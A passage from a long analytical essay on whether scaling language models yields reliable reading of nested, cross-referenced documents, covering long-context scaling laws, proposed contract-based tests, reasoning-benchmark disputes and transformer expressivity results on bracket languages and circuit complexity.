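The fourth premise is attractive because a model that reached the floor would match the true distribution of text and so would have captured every usable relation. Above the floor, the average loss guarantees much less. If a model's loss exceeds the floor by $\delta$ bits, its excess on a fraction $f$ of tokens can be as high as $\delta/f$. The model is guaranteed to be within 1 bit of perfect on our one token in 10,000 only if $\delta$ is below 0.0001 bits. Even with unlimited data, the formula reaches that point at about $8 \times 10^{19}$ parameters, or 80 million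 times the size of a trillion-parameter model. A model may well acquire the skill long before then, but we can't predict when from the curve.

Particular abilities can also improve or decline differently from the average. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 exam subjects but did worse on four. When an answer depends on several steps, steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. The pump contract example requires four passages. If a model handles each correctly half the time, independently, it gets all four right 6 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate on each passage to 90 per cent raises that figure to 66 per cent.

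The third premise has held up fairly well as a forecast of average loss. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates in compute. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) has lower extrapolation error in most comparisons. Neither result is evidence about which abilities come with lower loss.

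### Loss deep into a text

The loss on late tokens is more informative, because distant structure could help there. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law with position in a 1,024-token window, and that models learn short-range regularities first. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models over contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. At that length, loss was still falling on web text and Wikipedia but had levelled off on poetry. In a model they trained themselves, short-range prediction settled quickly while long-range prediction kept improving, the order the fourth premise predicts.

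It is less clear what the models gain from all that distant text. Someone who knows that a document is about pumps will find "pump" unsurprising on page 100 without having read clause 14. Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind, in which all parts of a text share a hidden variable such as its topic. They note that the words would then have to be very predictable once the variable was known, at less than half a bit per character, which makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to uncertainty about a text's effective grammar, which shrinks as the reader sees more of the text. Here too, a model could reduce the uncertainty without connecting one particular clause to another.

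The most direct recent evidence comes from Qiao and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law only to tokens that distant text helps predict. They trained models with 31 million to 821 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary tables), first on short sequences and then on 32,000-token ones. Loss on the selected tokens fell predictably with model size and with the amount of short-sequence and long-sequence data. A fit to the smaller models predicted the largest model's progress through about 100 billion tokens of long text, more than eight times as much long text as the fit used. The largest model's scores on long-document tests rose with this progress, and the gains mostly lasted through further training.

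This supports the case for scale because it shows that the benefit of using distant text is large enough for even small models to keep learning from it. But the test-score gains during that training came mainly from retrieval tasks of medium difficulty, where the answer lies in one or a few places. The measure includes a token only if the reference model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, could already predict it from the full text, so it leaves out relations too hard for that model. The fitted law must also fail at some point, because with enough data it predicts a negative loss, which is impossible.

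Two other results complicate this case. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that a bigger drop in loss from early to late tokens may only mean that the model got worse at predicting the early ones. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of up to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the training window. Performance peaked with windows of around 8,192 tokens for general language prediction and around 2,048 for tests of language understanding and knowledge, then fell as the windows got longer.

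Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information in its parameters when it can look it up in its context. They tested the models on ordinary short inputs, so the result shows a drawback of long windows outside long-document tasks. A model reading the pump contract should rely on its context. In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned with relevant documents in their context were later more easily misled by false documents.

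### Arguments from history

Some of the confidence in scale comes from the history of AI. "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, argues that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where hand-built expertise helped for a while and then held researchers back. By analogy, a bigger model that has learned to handle section trees and cross-references will eventually outperform hand-written rules for them. That could be true, but Sutton recommends search and learning in general, so LeCun could cite the same essay in favour of training on video. Sutton has since criticised language models for learning from what people wrote rather than from experience.

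Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues against the idea that machines lack some essential ingredient. He sets aside first-person experience and argues that human thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that current models can replicate the parts of consciousness it does depend on. The word "think" matters to him because people who deny that AI can think go on to predict that it will never carry a line of reasoning through to a new case. He is right that this prediction doesn't follow, but neither does the opposite one. Masley says explicitly that he isn't claiming AI can do all the thinking people can, and a system that thinks may still lose track of an amendment in a long document.

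Scott Alexander's argument, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that scaling trends may forecast AGI well even if language models can't get there. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $a$ years will last about $a$ more. His figures fit the formula

$$P(\text{new paradigm within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

Transformers are nine years old, and from this he estimates a 25 per cent chance of an equally big advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. He adds that laboratories will try new methods as soon as scaling stalls, and progress will then resume from wherever language models stopped.

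The formula mostly expresses ignorance, since it would give the same answer for any nine-year-old idea. It also does not help predict whether the next advance will supply the missing ability. The second part of the argument is better, but it requires laboratories to notice the stall. Because structure accounts for so little of the loss, they would have to notice it from failed tasks while the loss curve still looked normal. Alexander is defending a forecast, which could be right even if the strong claim is false.

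### More pretraining, or more of everything

Sutskever no longer seems to support the strong claim. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

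The weaker claim is harder to dismiss, partly because reinforcement learning weakens the few-tokens objection. In pretraining, the word "Supplier" at the end of a judgment is one token among tens of thousands. If a developer turns the same case into a problem with a checkable answer, the entire reward depends on that word. Written reasoning also gives the model many passes through its layers before it answers.

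This only works if someone writes good problems. With two parties to choose from, guessing earns the reward half the time, so developers would need versions of the contract in which a small edit changes who is liable. The model also has to succeed occasionally, or there will be no correct answers to reinforce.

Extra reasoning may help less as documents get longer. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) tested models on two artificial search tasks, one of which involved finding a bug in a growing body of code. Accuracy fell sharply with length, and written reasoning helped on short inputs but hardly at all on long ones. The paper proposes using the computation to train the model further at the time of answering instead. This arguably fits the weaker claim, since it still uses more computation, but it differs from the usual approach, in which a finished model reads a document and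 thinks for longer.

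## Tests that can tell a learned rule from a matched pattern

One right answer about the pump contract is consistent with every view in this dispute, because a model can name the right party by guessing. A better test is to change one thing about a document and check whether the answer changes as it should.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, asks whether language models' reasoning is really limited, whether scale will remove the limit if there is one, and whether software around the model can make up for it if scale won't. The same questions apply to document structure. They lead to three views that a test could distinguish: models only match patterns, scale is enough, or the structure has to come from outside the model.

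### What each view predicts

"Patterns only" here covers verbatim recall, local word statistics and swapping parts that were interchangeable in the training data. It excludes abstract templates with slots, because including them would make its predictions the same as the scale view's. In the table, a harness is the software around a model that selects the input for each call to the model.

| Test | Patterns only | Scale suffices | Structure supplied from outside |
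|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, changed structure | The answer stays what it usually is in similar documents, even in large models | The answer follows the change, more often in larger models | The answer follows the change once a harness picks out the passages that matter |
| Same structure, changed words | Accuracy falls as the wording gets less familiar | The fall shrinks as models grow | The fall is small if the harness keeps track of the links |
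| Longer documents, same difficulty | Accuracy falls soon after the lengths seen in training | Accuracy holds up for longer in larger models | Accuracy falls for the model alone and holds up with a harness |
| Structures absent from training | Failure, even when every part is familiar | Growing success at combining familiar parts | Success where the harness can split the problem into familiar parts |
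| Changes to internal representations | The model has no internal record of the relation, or changing it doesn't affect the answer | Changing the record of which clause applies changes the answer to match | No firm prediction, since the record may be in the harness |

The most informative test keeps a document's words and changes its structure, because the patterns-only view and the scale view predict different results for any large model. Making the document longer is the least informative test, because everyone expects some loss of accuracy and the disagreement is only over how much and how soon.

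Testing the scale view requires models of several sizes, and testing the last column requires running every test with and without a harness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) made this second comparison in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, training a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and testing it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With a harness that could split long tasks into short pieces, scores on the long versions rose about as much as training scores, while the model alone improved less. A sceptic could accept this result, because each piece the model saw was of a familiar kind.

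### A test built from the pump contract

Take the pump contract without clause 14 or the amendment, and write the exception into the clause that it limits. One clause makes the Supplier liable for every Delivery Loss, and a neighbouring clause makes it liable for late delivery. One of them ends with the sentence "This clause does not apply where the Buyer's own carrier is at fault." The accident with the Buyer's haulier is the same as before. There are four ways to arrange the clauses:

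| Version | Earlier clause | Later clause | Is the Supplier liable for the crate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivery Loss, with the exception | Late delivery | No |
| B | Delivery Loss | Late delivery, with the exception | Yes |
| C | Late delivery | Delivery Loss, with the exception | No |
| D | Late delivery, with the exception | Delivery Loss | Yes |

Document B moves one sentence of A, the exception, to the end of the next clause. The two documents contain the same words, but in B the Supplier pays instead. Document C, the control, also moves the exception down the page, but its clause moves with it, so the answer is the same as in A.

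A model gets two of the four versions right if it always gives the same answer, or if it excuses the Supplier whenever the exception appears in the earlier clause. The test should count a contract as solved only if the model gets all four versions right. Random guessing would achieve this 6 per cent of the time, and a model that applies the rule but makes independent errors on 5 per cent of its answers would achieve it 81 per cent of the time. Each clause should also run to several pages, with the exception at the end. In a short clause, the exception would be right beside the kind of loss it covers, and a model could rely on the nearest words.

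A serious version would need a few hundred such contracts, with different goods, parties and exceptions. The results would favour the patterns-only view if a model solved few of them, its errors leaned towards what such contracts usually say, and bigger models did no better. If the share solved rose with model size to about what lawyers manage, and stayed there on 200-page versions with invented terms, that would be strong evidence against the patterns-only view.

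If structure must come from outside the model, the model should do poorly on the full contract but well when it sees only the two clauses that matter. A harness that finds those clauses should then close most of the gap. If the model fails even on the two clauses alone, fetching the right pages won't help.

These scores mean little without people's scores on the same contracts. Lawyers lose track of exceptions too, and people made plenty of mistakes on Studdiford and Lupyan's much shorter problems. If a model and the lawyers both solve 80 per cent of the contracts, the model's score doesn't show a weakness specific to models. People's answers also help identify bad questions, since a question on which careful lawyers disagree may have no single right answer. For a fair comparison, the lawyers should have notes and a search function if the model has a harness.

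*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) ran a similar test on whole research papers. The researchers had one language model make edits that undermined a paper's argument and another make harmless ones, such as changing American spelling to British. The automatic reviewers missed the faulty reasoning. But human checkers found that only 90.2 per cent of the edits meant to be damaging affected the paper's soundness. The rest distort the scoring, because a reviewer that correctly ignored them would appear to have missed an error.

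Edits can also make a document odd in ways unrelated to what is being tested. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) kept only edited documents that had the same number of tokens, number of statements, correct answer and answer position as the original. These documents still repeated the answer in a way that never happened in training, so the researchers also discarded cases where the model put less than half its probability on the two candidate answers.

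Control edits matter because changes that leave the answer the same can also lower accuracy. The order of the conditions in a logic problem doesn't affect its solution, but shuffling them significantly lowered reasoning models' accuracy in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026). In the contract test, extra errors after the move from A to B are evidence about scope only if they outnumber those after the move from A to C.

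### Changed details in school maths

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on problems whose names and numbers had been changed but whose structure stayed the same. The team turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each one 50 times. Google's small Gemma 2 9B scored 87 per cent on the original questions and 79.1 per cent on the new ones. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95 to 94.9 per cent.

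Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in accuracy as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the results and objected that several of the drops could be chance. With only 100 original questions, a model whose true accuracy is 90 per cent could easily score anywhere from 84 to 96. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant on those assumptions, but reply that someone who understands a question should get every version right, so the scatter between versions is itself evidence. That is a good reason to score versions together, as in the contract test, but it doesn't answer the objection that several of the drops in average accuracy could be chance.

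Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five from his total. On questions like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7 to 77.4. These drops are too big to be chance. They are failures on a control edit, because the models' answers changed when the right answer had not.

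A child might not do better, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report no children's scores. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so some pupils may well subtract the kiwis too. Some items are also ambiguous. One asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation matters.

Even among these 2024 models, the stronger ones coped better with added difficulty. Adding two conditions that affected the answer lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 91.7 to 72.4 per cent, while o1-preview's rose slightly to 94.0 per cent.

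Another test from this period, an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, changed the words much more. In Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The obfuscated version replaces the names of actions and objects with unrelated words or random strings. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* originally treated the near-total failure of the biggest models on this version as the strongest evidence that scale wouldn't help. Its author later added that o1-preview did much better on both versions, and that this was a significant reason to think language models can reason generally. The test was also flawed, because in some problems one object could "feast" another, and others used random strings that people would hardly be able to follow. Invented nouns in ordinary grammar would work better for the contract.

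### Bigger sums and taller towers

Other experiments keep the rule the same but make the problem bigger. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on bigger ones, even when its training examples spelled out the steps.

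Correct answers tended to be ones whose partial calculations appeared often in the training data. This is fairly weak evidence of pattern matching, because the most frequent calculations may also be the easiest. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers came with at least one error in the working. That is hard to explain if the model got its answers by following the steps it wrote.

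Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate on long problems. Their limit on accuracy has the same form as Miranda's two-state formula, but they assume the recovery rate is tiny because they count only recoveries that happen by chance. A model that checks its work can also recover by correcting the errors it finds.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got 25 tries at each size. They did well on small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero on larger towers. Giving them the algorithm didn't improve their results. Near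 the point of collapse, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results mostly reflected the design of the test. River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat, but models still scored zero for failing to solve it. In Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for only about 12 disks. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm numbers.

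Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and performance still collapsed. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,600 tokens, which is far below the limit, yet the first wrong move came at around move 40. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much, but that can't explain a wrong move. The program isn't decisive either, because code for this puzzle is so common that a model could recite it.

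Comparing performance across puzzles gives better evidence of pattern matching. Claude made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only four on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, have a different explanation for the collapse. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication and a ten-disk tower with scrambled labels and an explicit rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed as the tasks got longer. They argue that small errors in attention add up over the text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. In the simple case where errors can go in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy becomes

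$$a = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{rc^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the length of the task and $r$ is a noise rate. If accuracy is 98 per cent at some length, it is 63 per cent at twice that length and 22 per cent at four times. The model could be applying the same correct rule throughout.

The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, perhaps because the model switched methods depending on the length of the numbers. The formula fitted again when the prompt specified one method. Labelling each digit with its place raised Flash's multiplication score above Pro's score without labels. These results support the view that the errors come from noise rather than a missing rule, although fitting a curve to accuracy does not measure attention directly.

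A sudden collapse alone therefore can't distinguish between the views. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine scaled puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which both now have successors. The researchers assumed that real reasoning would degrade gradually and pattern matching would collapse abruptly, and they found abrupt declines, often of more than 50 per cent.

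But their own formula for the tower compounds errors the same way LeCun's does, which undermines the assumption. If each move is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct solution is 77 per cent for 8 disks, 36 per cent for 10 and 2 per cent for 12. So a solver who knows the rule perfectly but slips once in a thousand moves would seem to collapse. Utsho and colleagues also found that gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others, which is better evidence for the patterns-only view.

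*LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner design for the tower and a checkers puzzle. It gives the model the strategy and compares one long run with single steps, each in a fresh context. A model that gets the single steps right but fails the long run knows the rule but can't apply it reliably over many steps. That distinction matters for the theory, but someone who needs a long contract read correctly still can't rely on such a model.

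### Other reasons for a high or low score

Four confounds come up repeatedly in these disputes, and each would affect the contract test too.

- The model may have trained on the test. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. This might mean that the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. New, unpublished contracts would avoid the problem.
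- The model may be able to guess without reading the document. Dziri and colleagues found that models picked up shortcuts in multiplication, such as getting the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers. Asking who is liable without supplying the contract would show how far guessing gets.
- The model may run out of room to answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, generally capped output at 16,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer. Testers should report how many answers hit the cap.
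- Longer problems may also be harder. A taller tower needs more moves, and a longer contract usually has more exceptions. Jain and Velingker kept their synthetic documents at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder in other ways. In one version, the model has to find a run of alphabetically sorted words within a single list, while decoy runs cross from one list into the next. Accuracy generally fell as they made the tasks harder, so a low score on a long document needn't be due to its length. The contract test can do the reverse by adding irrelevant clauses, which makes the document longer but leaves the reasoning the same.

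## Whether a transformer can compute nested structure

Training can only teach a transformer to compute what some setting of its parameters would allow. If no setting let it follow nested clauses, the sceptics would be right, and more text and bigger models of the same design wouldn't help. What a transformer could compute with ideal parameters is a mathematical question with fairly clear answers, although the theorems depend on assumptions that people tend to leave out when they cite them.

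### Brackets as a model of nesting

The simplest model of nesting is a string of brackets. A Dyck language contains every string in which the brackets close in the right order. With round and square brackets, "([()])" belongs to the language and "[(])" doesn't, because the square bracket closes while the round one inside it is still open. In a contract, the opening bracket might stand for the start of an exception and the closing one for the end of its scope.

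Brackets matter to the study of syntax because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be derived from a Dyck language, a set of strings of correctly matched brackets. The derivation filters the strings with a simple finite-state rule and then relabels the symbols. Context-free languages are the standard formal model of syntax in both linguistics and programming.

An ordinary program checks brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a pile and removing it when its partner arrives. The height of the pile after $i$ tokens is the depth:

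$$d_i = (\text{brackets opened so far}) - (\text{brackets closed so far}).$$

A transformer has no stack, but Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed that two layers can do the same job. In the first layer, every position gives equal attention to all the tokens so far, with an opening bracket counting as $+1$ and a closing one as $-1$. The result is an average, $d_i/i$. For the string "([][])" it goes like this:

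| Position | Token | Counts as | Depth | Average | Bracket that must close next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | +1 | 1 | 1 | round |
| 2 | [ | +1 | 2 | 1 | square |
| 3 | ] | −1 | 1 | 1/3 | round |
| 4 | [ | +1 | 2 | 1/2 | square |
| 5 | ] | −1 | 1 | 1/5 | round |
| 6 | ) | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The averages at positions 1, 3 and 5 differ although the depth is the same. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, removes the division by $i$, so the vector's direction depends only on the depth. In the second layer, each position attends to the latest opening bracket at its own depth, which is always the innermost one still open. After the fifth token the depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one at the start, so the next bracket to close must be round.

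### Why length strains the method

Suppose one opening bracket among $n$ tokens becomes a closing one. Its contribution goes from $+1$ to $-1$, so the average changes by

$$\frac{2}{n} = 0.002 \text{ for } n = 1{,}000, \qquad \frac{2}{n} = 0.000002 \text{ for } n = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Layer normalisation can magnify a tiny change, but it magnifies errors too. Suppose each attention weight over $n$ tokens is independently off by a typical fraction $\varepsilon$. The errors partly cancel, leaving the average off by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. This is as large as the change from a flipped bracket when $\varepsilon = 2/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 6 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.2 per cent for a million. This rough estimate shows how a network with exactly the right rule could start miscounting as a text gets longer, much as Raju and Netrapalli argued about long sums.

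Hahn (2019) proved theorems based on this sensitivity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. One concerns hard attention, an idealisation in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. No hard-attention transformer of fixed size can recognise correct bracketing at every length, even with one type of bracket. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ doesn't grow with the length of the text. In a long enough string, some brackets that determine the correct answer therefore have no effect on the output.

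The same argument applies to parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Parity comes up in contracts with exceptions to exceptions. If a clause makes the Supplier liable and a series of nested exceptions all apply, each cancelling the provision before it, the Supplier pays exactly when the number of exceptions is even.

Hahn's result is weaker for soft attention, which real models use and which spreads its weight over many positions. If the network's operations are smooth and its parameters stay bounded, changing one symbol before the last moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string's length $n$. When changing one earlier symbol in a long string switches the required next bracket from round to square, the two final vectors are therefore almost identical. The network gives almost the same probabilities in both cases and does no better than chance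 at choosing the bracket type, which adds about 1 bit to its loss at such points.

This limits confidence rather than accuracy, since the right bracket could still get a slightly higher probability than the wrong one. Hahn also says that the results are asymptotic. For any maximum input length, someone can build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length by using more layers, more heads or larger parameters.

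Later constructions get around the theorems by dropping their assumptions. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) proves that five layers are enough to recognise correct bracketing at any depth, with any number of bracket types. The paper's network averages over many positions, which hard attention can't do, and its layer normalisation can magnify small differences by more than Hahn's smoothness assumption allows.

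If the nesting never goes deeper than some limit $D$, even hard attention is enough. Yao and colleagues built a network with $D+1$ layers, in which each of the first $D$ layers matches the innermost remaining brackets and the last layer checks for errors. Both this network and their two-layer one need each token's position encoded as a fraction of the text's length, and numbers whose precision grows with $\log n$. They also proved that hard attention can't work with less precision, even when brackets nest only two deep. But $\log_2 n$ is only about 20 bits for a million tokens, and real models have thousands of numbers at each position.

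### Matching brackets and working out what they mean

Reading nested clauses requires finding where each exception ends and working out what the clauses mean as a whole. The first task is easier, and the limits on the second come from circuit complexity.

A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can count any number of inputs and switch on when enough of them are on, for example more than half. These wide, shallow circuits are good at counting and comparing many items at once, but bad at long series of steps where each depends on the last, unless the problem has a shortcut.

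Transformers have much the same shape. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than $\log n$. Their paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) extends the proof to transformers whose vectors get wider as the text grows, provided the growth is polynomial.

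The next class up, NC1, allows the number of layers to grow with $\log n$, though each gate takes only two inputs. Evaluating a formula of ands and ors nested to any depth is as hard as anything in NC1. So is tracking some simple systems with only a few dozen possible states. For example, each amendment in a long series might rearrange the texts of the same five numbered clauses. To find which text now has a given number, a reader has to combine all the rearrangements in order, and nobody knows a way to do this in TC0.

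The argument shows only that nobody knows a way, because TC0 and NC1 might turn out to be equal. Until autumn 2026, complexity theorists would have called a resolution unlikely any time soon. Aaronson's blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), describes AI-generated proofs that VP differs from VNP (an algebraic cousin of P versus NP) and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. None of the results he lists concerns TC0. He expects a proof that P differs from NP before long, but that wouldn't settle this question either, since those classes are far larger. Whether TC0 differs from NC1 therefore still seems to be open, and the limits that assume it does remain conditional. Hahn's hard-attention theorem doesn't depend on any such conjecture.

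If the two classes turned out to be equal, this argument against transformers would fail, but transformers might still be unable to evaluate every formula, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute in one pass.

### Letting the depth grow

All these limits assume that the number of layers stays the same while the text gets longer. Researchers have studied what happens when it doesn't, mostly with looped and padded transformers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines a looped transformer as one that runs the same block of layers several times, and a padded transformer as one that gets extra blank tokens after its input as working space.

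Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about $\log_2 n$ loops are enough to recognise any regular language, the formal class that includes the clause-shuffling problem. The first loop merges neighbouring amendments, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the next loop merges those results in pairs, and so on. A thousand amendments take ten loops and a million take twenty.

A similar proof covers following links through a graph, which is a good model of cross-references. The transformer first records which clauses refer directly to which others. It then finds the pairs connected by a chain of at most two references, then four, then eight. Because the reach doubles at each step, a transformer can follow a chain with many more references than it has layers. For 1,000 clauses, the construction needs 38 layers and a billion padding tokens. The input must also be a complete table of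 which clause refers to which, so the result is more informative about depth than about how anyone would build a contract reader.

Turned around, the theorems show how far an ordinary model with $d$ layers can get. For any regular language, some $d$-layer transformer handles all strings of up to

$$2^{(d-9)/4} + 1$$

tokens. This gives about 54 tokens for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80 layers. (The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as high, which don't match its own formula.) These are guarantees from one construction, so a better one might go further.

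Experiments on a shuffling task with five objects agreed with the theory surprisingly well. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 moves and recorded the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling that length took about five more layers, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven moves. This matters for the argument about scale because two models with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in how long a series of changes they can follow in a single pass.

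Chain of thought also adds depth, but a model is still confined to TC0 if its number of written steps grows only as $\log n$. With one step per amendment, the shuffling problem becomes easy, because the model can write down the current order after each amendment and make one update at a time. An earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites this result as a reason not to dismiss general reasoning as impossible, but notes that next-token training might not produce such reasoning.

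What about full context-free syntax, where the reader has to find the tree as well as check it? Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, answered this for looped, padded transformers. Their method asks of each stretch of text whether some rule of the grammar could have produced it. Any tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, so the network can split the problem there and finish in about $\log n$ rounds. But it doesn't know in advance where that node is, so it has to consider all the candidates at once, and this takes an enormous amount of padding:

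| Kind of language | Loops grow as | Padding grows as | Rough padding for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | $\log n$ | $n^6$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Unambiguous (one possible tree per text) | $\log^2 n$ | $n^3$ | $10^9$ |
| Unambiguous, with at most one nested part per rule | $\log n$ | $n^2$ | $10^6$ |

The last column leaves out constant factors. Much of the required computation comes from ambiguity, which programming languages are designed to avoid and contracts often aren't. These figures are for the best constructions in the paper, and nobody has proved that the padding is necessary.

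Jerad and colleagues also trained small models on several such languages. On and-or formulas written with each operator after the parts it joins, looping raised the best accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent. On strings with two types of bracket, looping with padding raised it from 83 to 87 per cent. In theory, perfect scores are possible on both, and on the brackets even without looping, so most of the remaining errors must come from training.

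### How much a reader has to remember

Processing a long text takes memory as well as depth. Recurrent networks, and newer designs such as the state-space model Mamba, process a text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of it. A transformer with full attention keeps vectors for every earlier token and can access any of them.

A fixed-size summary is enough for nesting alone. A reader that goes through the text once has to remember which brackets are open, which takes about $D \log_2 k$ bits for depth $D$ and $k$ types of bracket. With eight types nested ten deep, that is 30 bits. Yao and colleagues found that small transformers needed less memory than recurrent networks to learn this bracket language (vectors of 20 numbers rather than 40 to pass 90 per cent accuracy on longer strings), but both amounts are small.

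A document's content takes up far more room. Suppose a contract defines 500 terms and a question at the end could depend on any of them. A model with a fixed-size summary has to store all 500 definitions before it reaches the question. If the question comes first, the model can discard most of them, so the order of the prompt should matter a great deal for these designs.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, put this in general terms. Split a text of $n$ tokens into halves $A$ and $B$. The information they share, $I(A;B)$, is the number of bits that knowing the first half saves in predicting the second. Chen and colleagues estimate that it grows as a power of the length. A model that reads $A$, keeps a summary of $s$ bits and then predicts $B$ from the summary can't save more than $s$ bits, so to capture everything it needs

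$$s \;\ge\; I(A;B) \;\propto\; n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

If $\beta$ were 0.5, for example, a text 100 times longer would need a summary ten times larger. A summary of fixed size will therefore be too small for texts beyond some length, though a big one may be enough for every document people actually use. Full attention easily meets the condition because its memory grows in proportion to $n$.

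A transformer can have room for the information and still use it badly. For example, it can hold the pump contract's amendment in memory but answer from the old clause 14. The shared information also includes names, topic and style, so it isn't a measure of structure. The computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length. A text ten times longer therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation with full attention, but ten times as much with a recurrent network.

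### What this means for real documents

Real documents are long, but their nesting is shallow. Yao and colleagues cite linguistic research showing that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. Stories and arguments can nest further, but probably not by much, and a contract with ten levels of headings would be unusual. A network that handles one level of nesting per layer has more than enough layers for this. The pump contract needs even fewer, since only two links connect clause 9 to the amendment through clause 14. Transformers can therefore represent the structure of such a document, whether or not training produces models that do.

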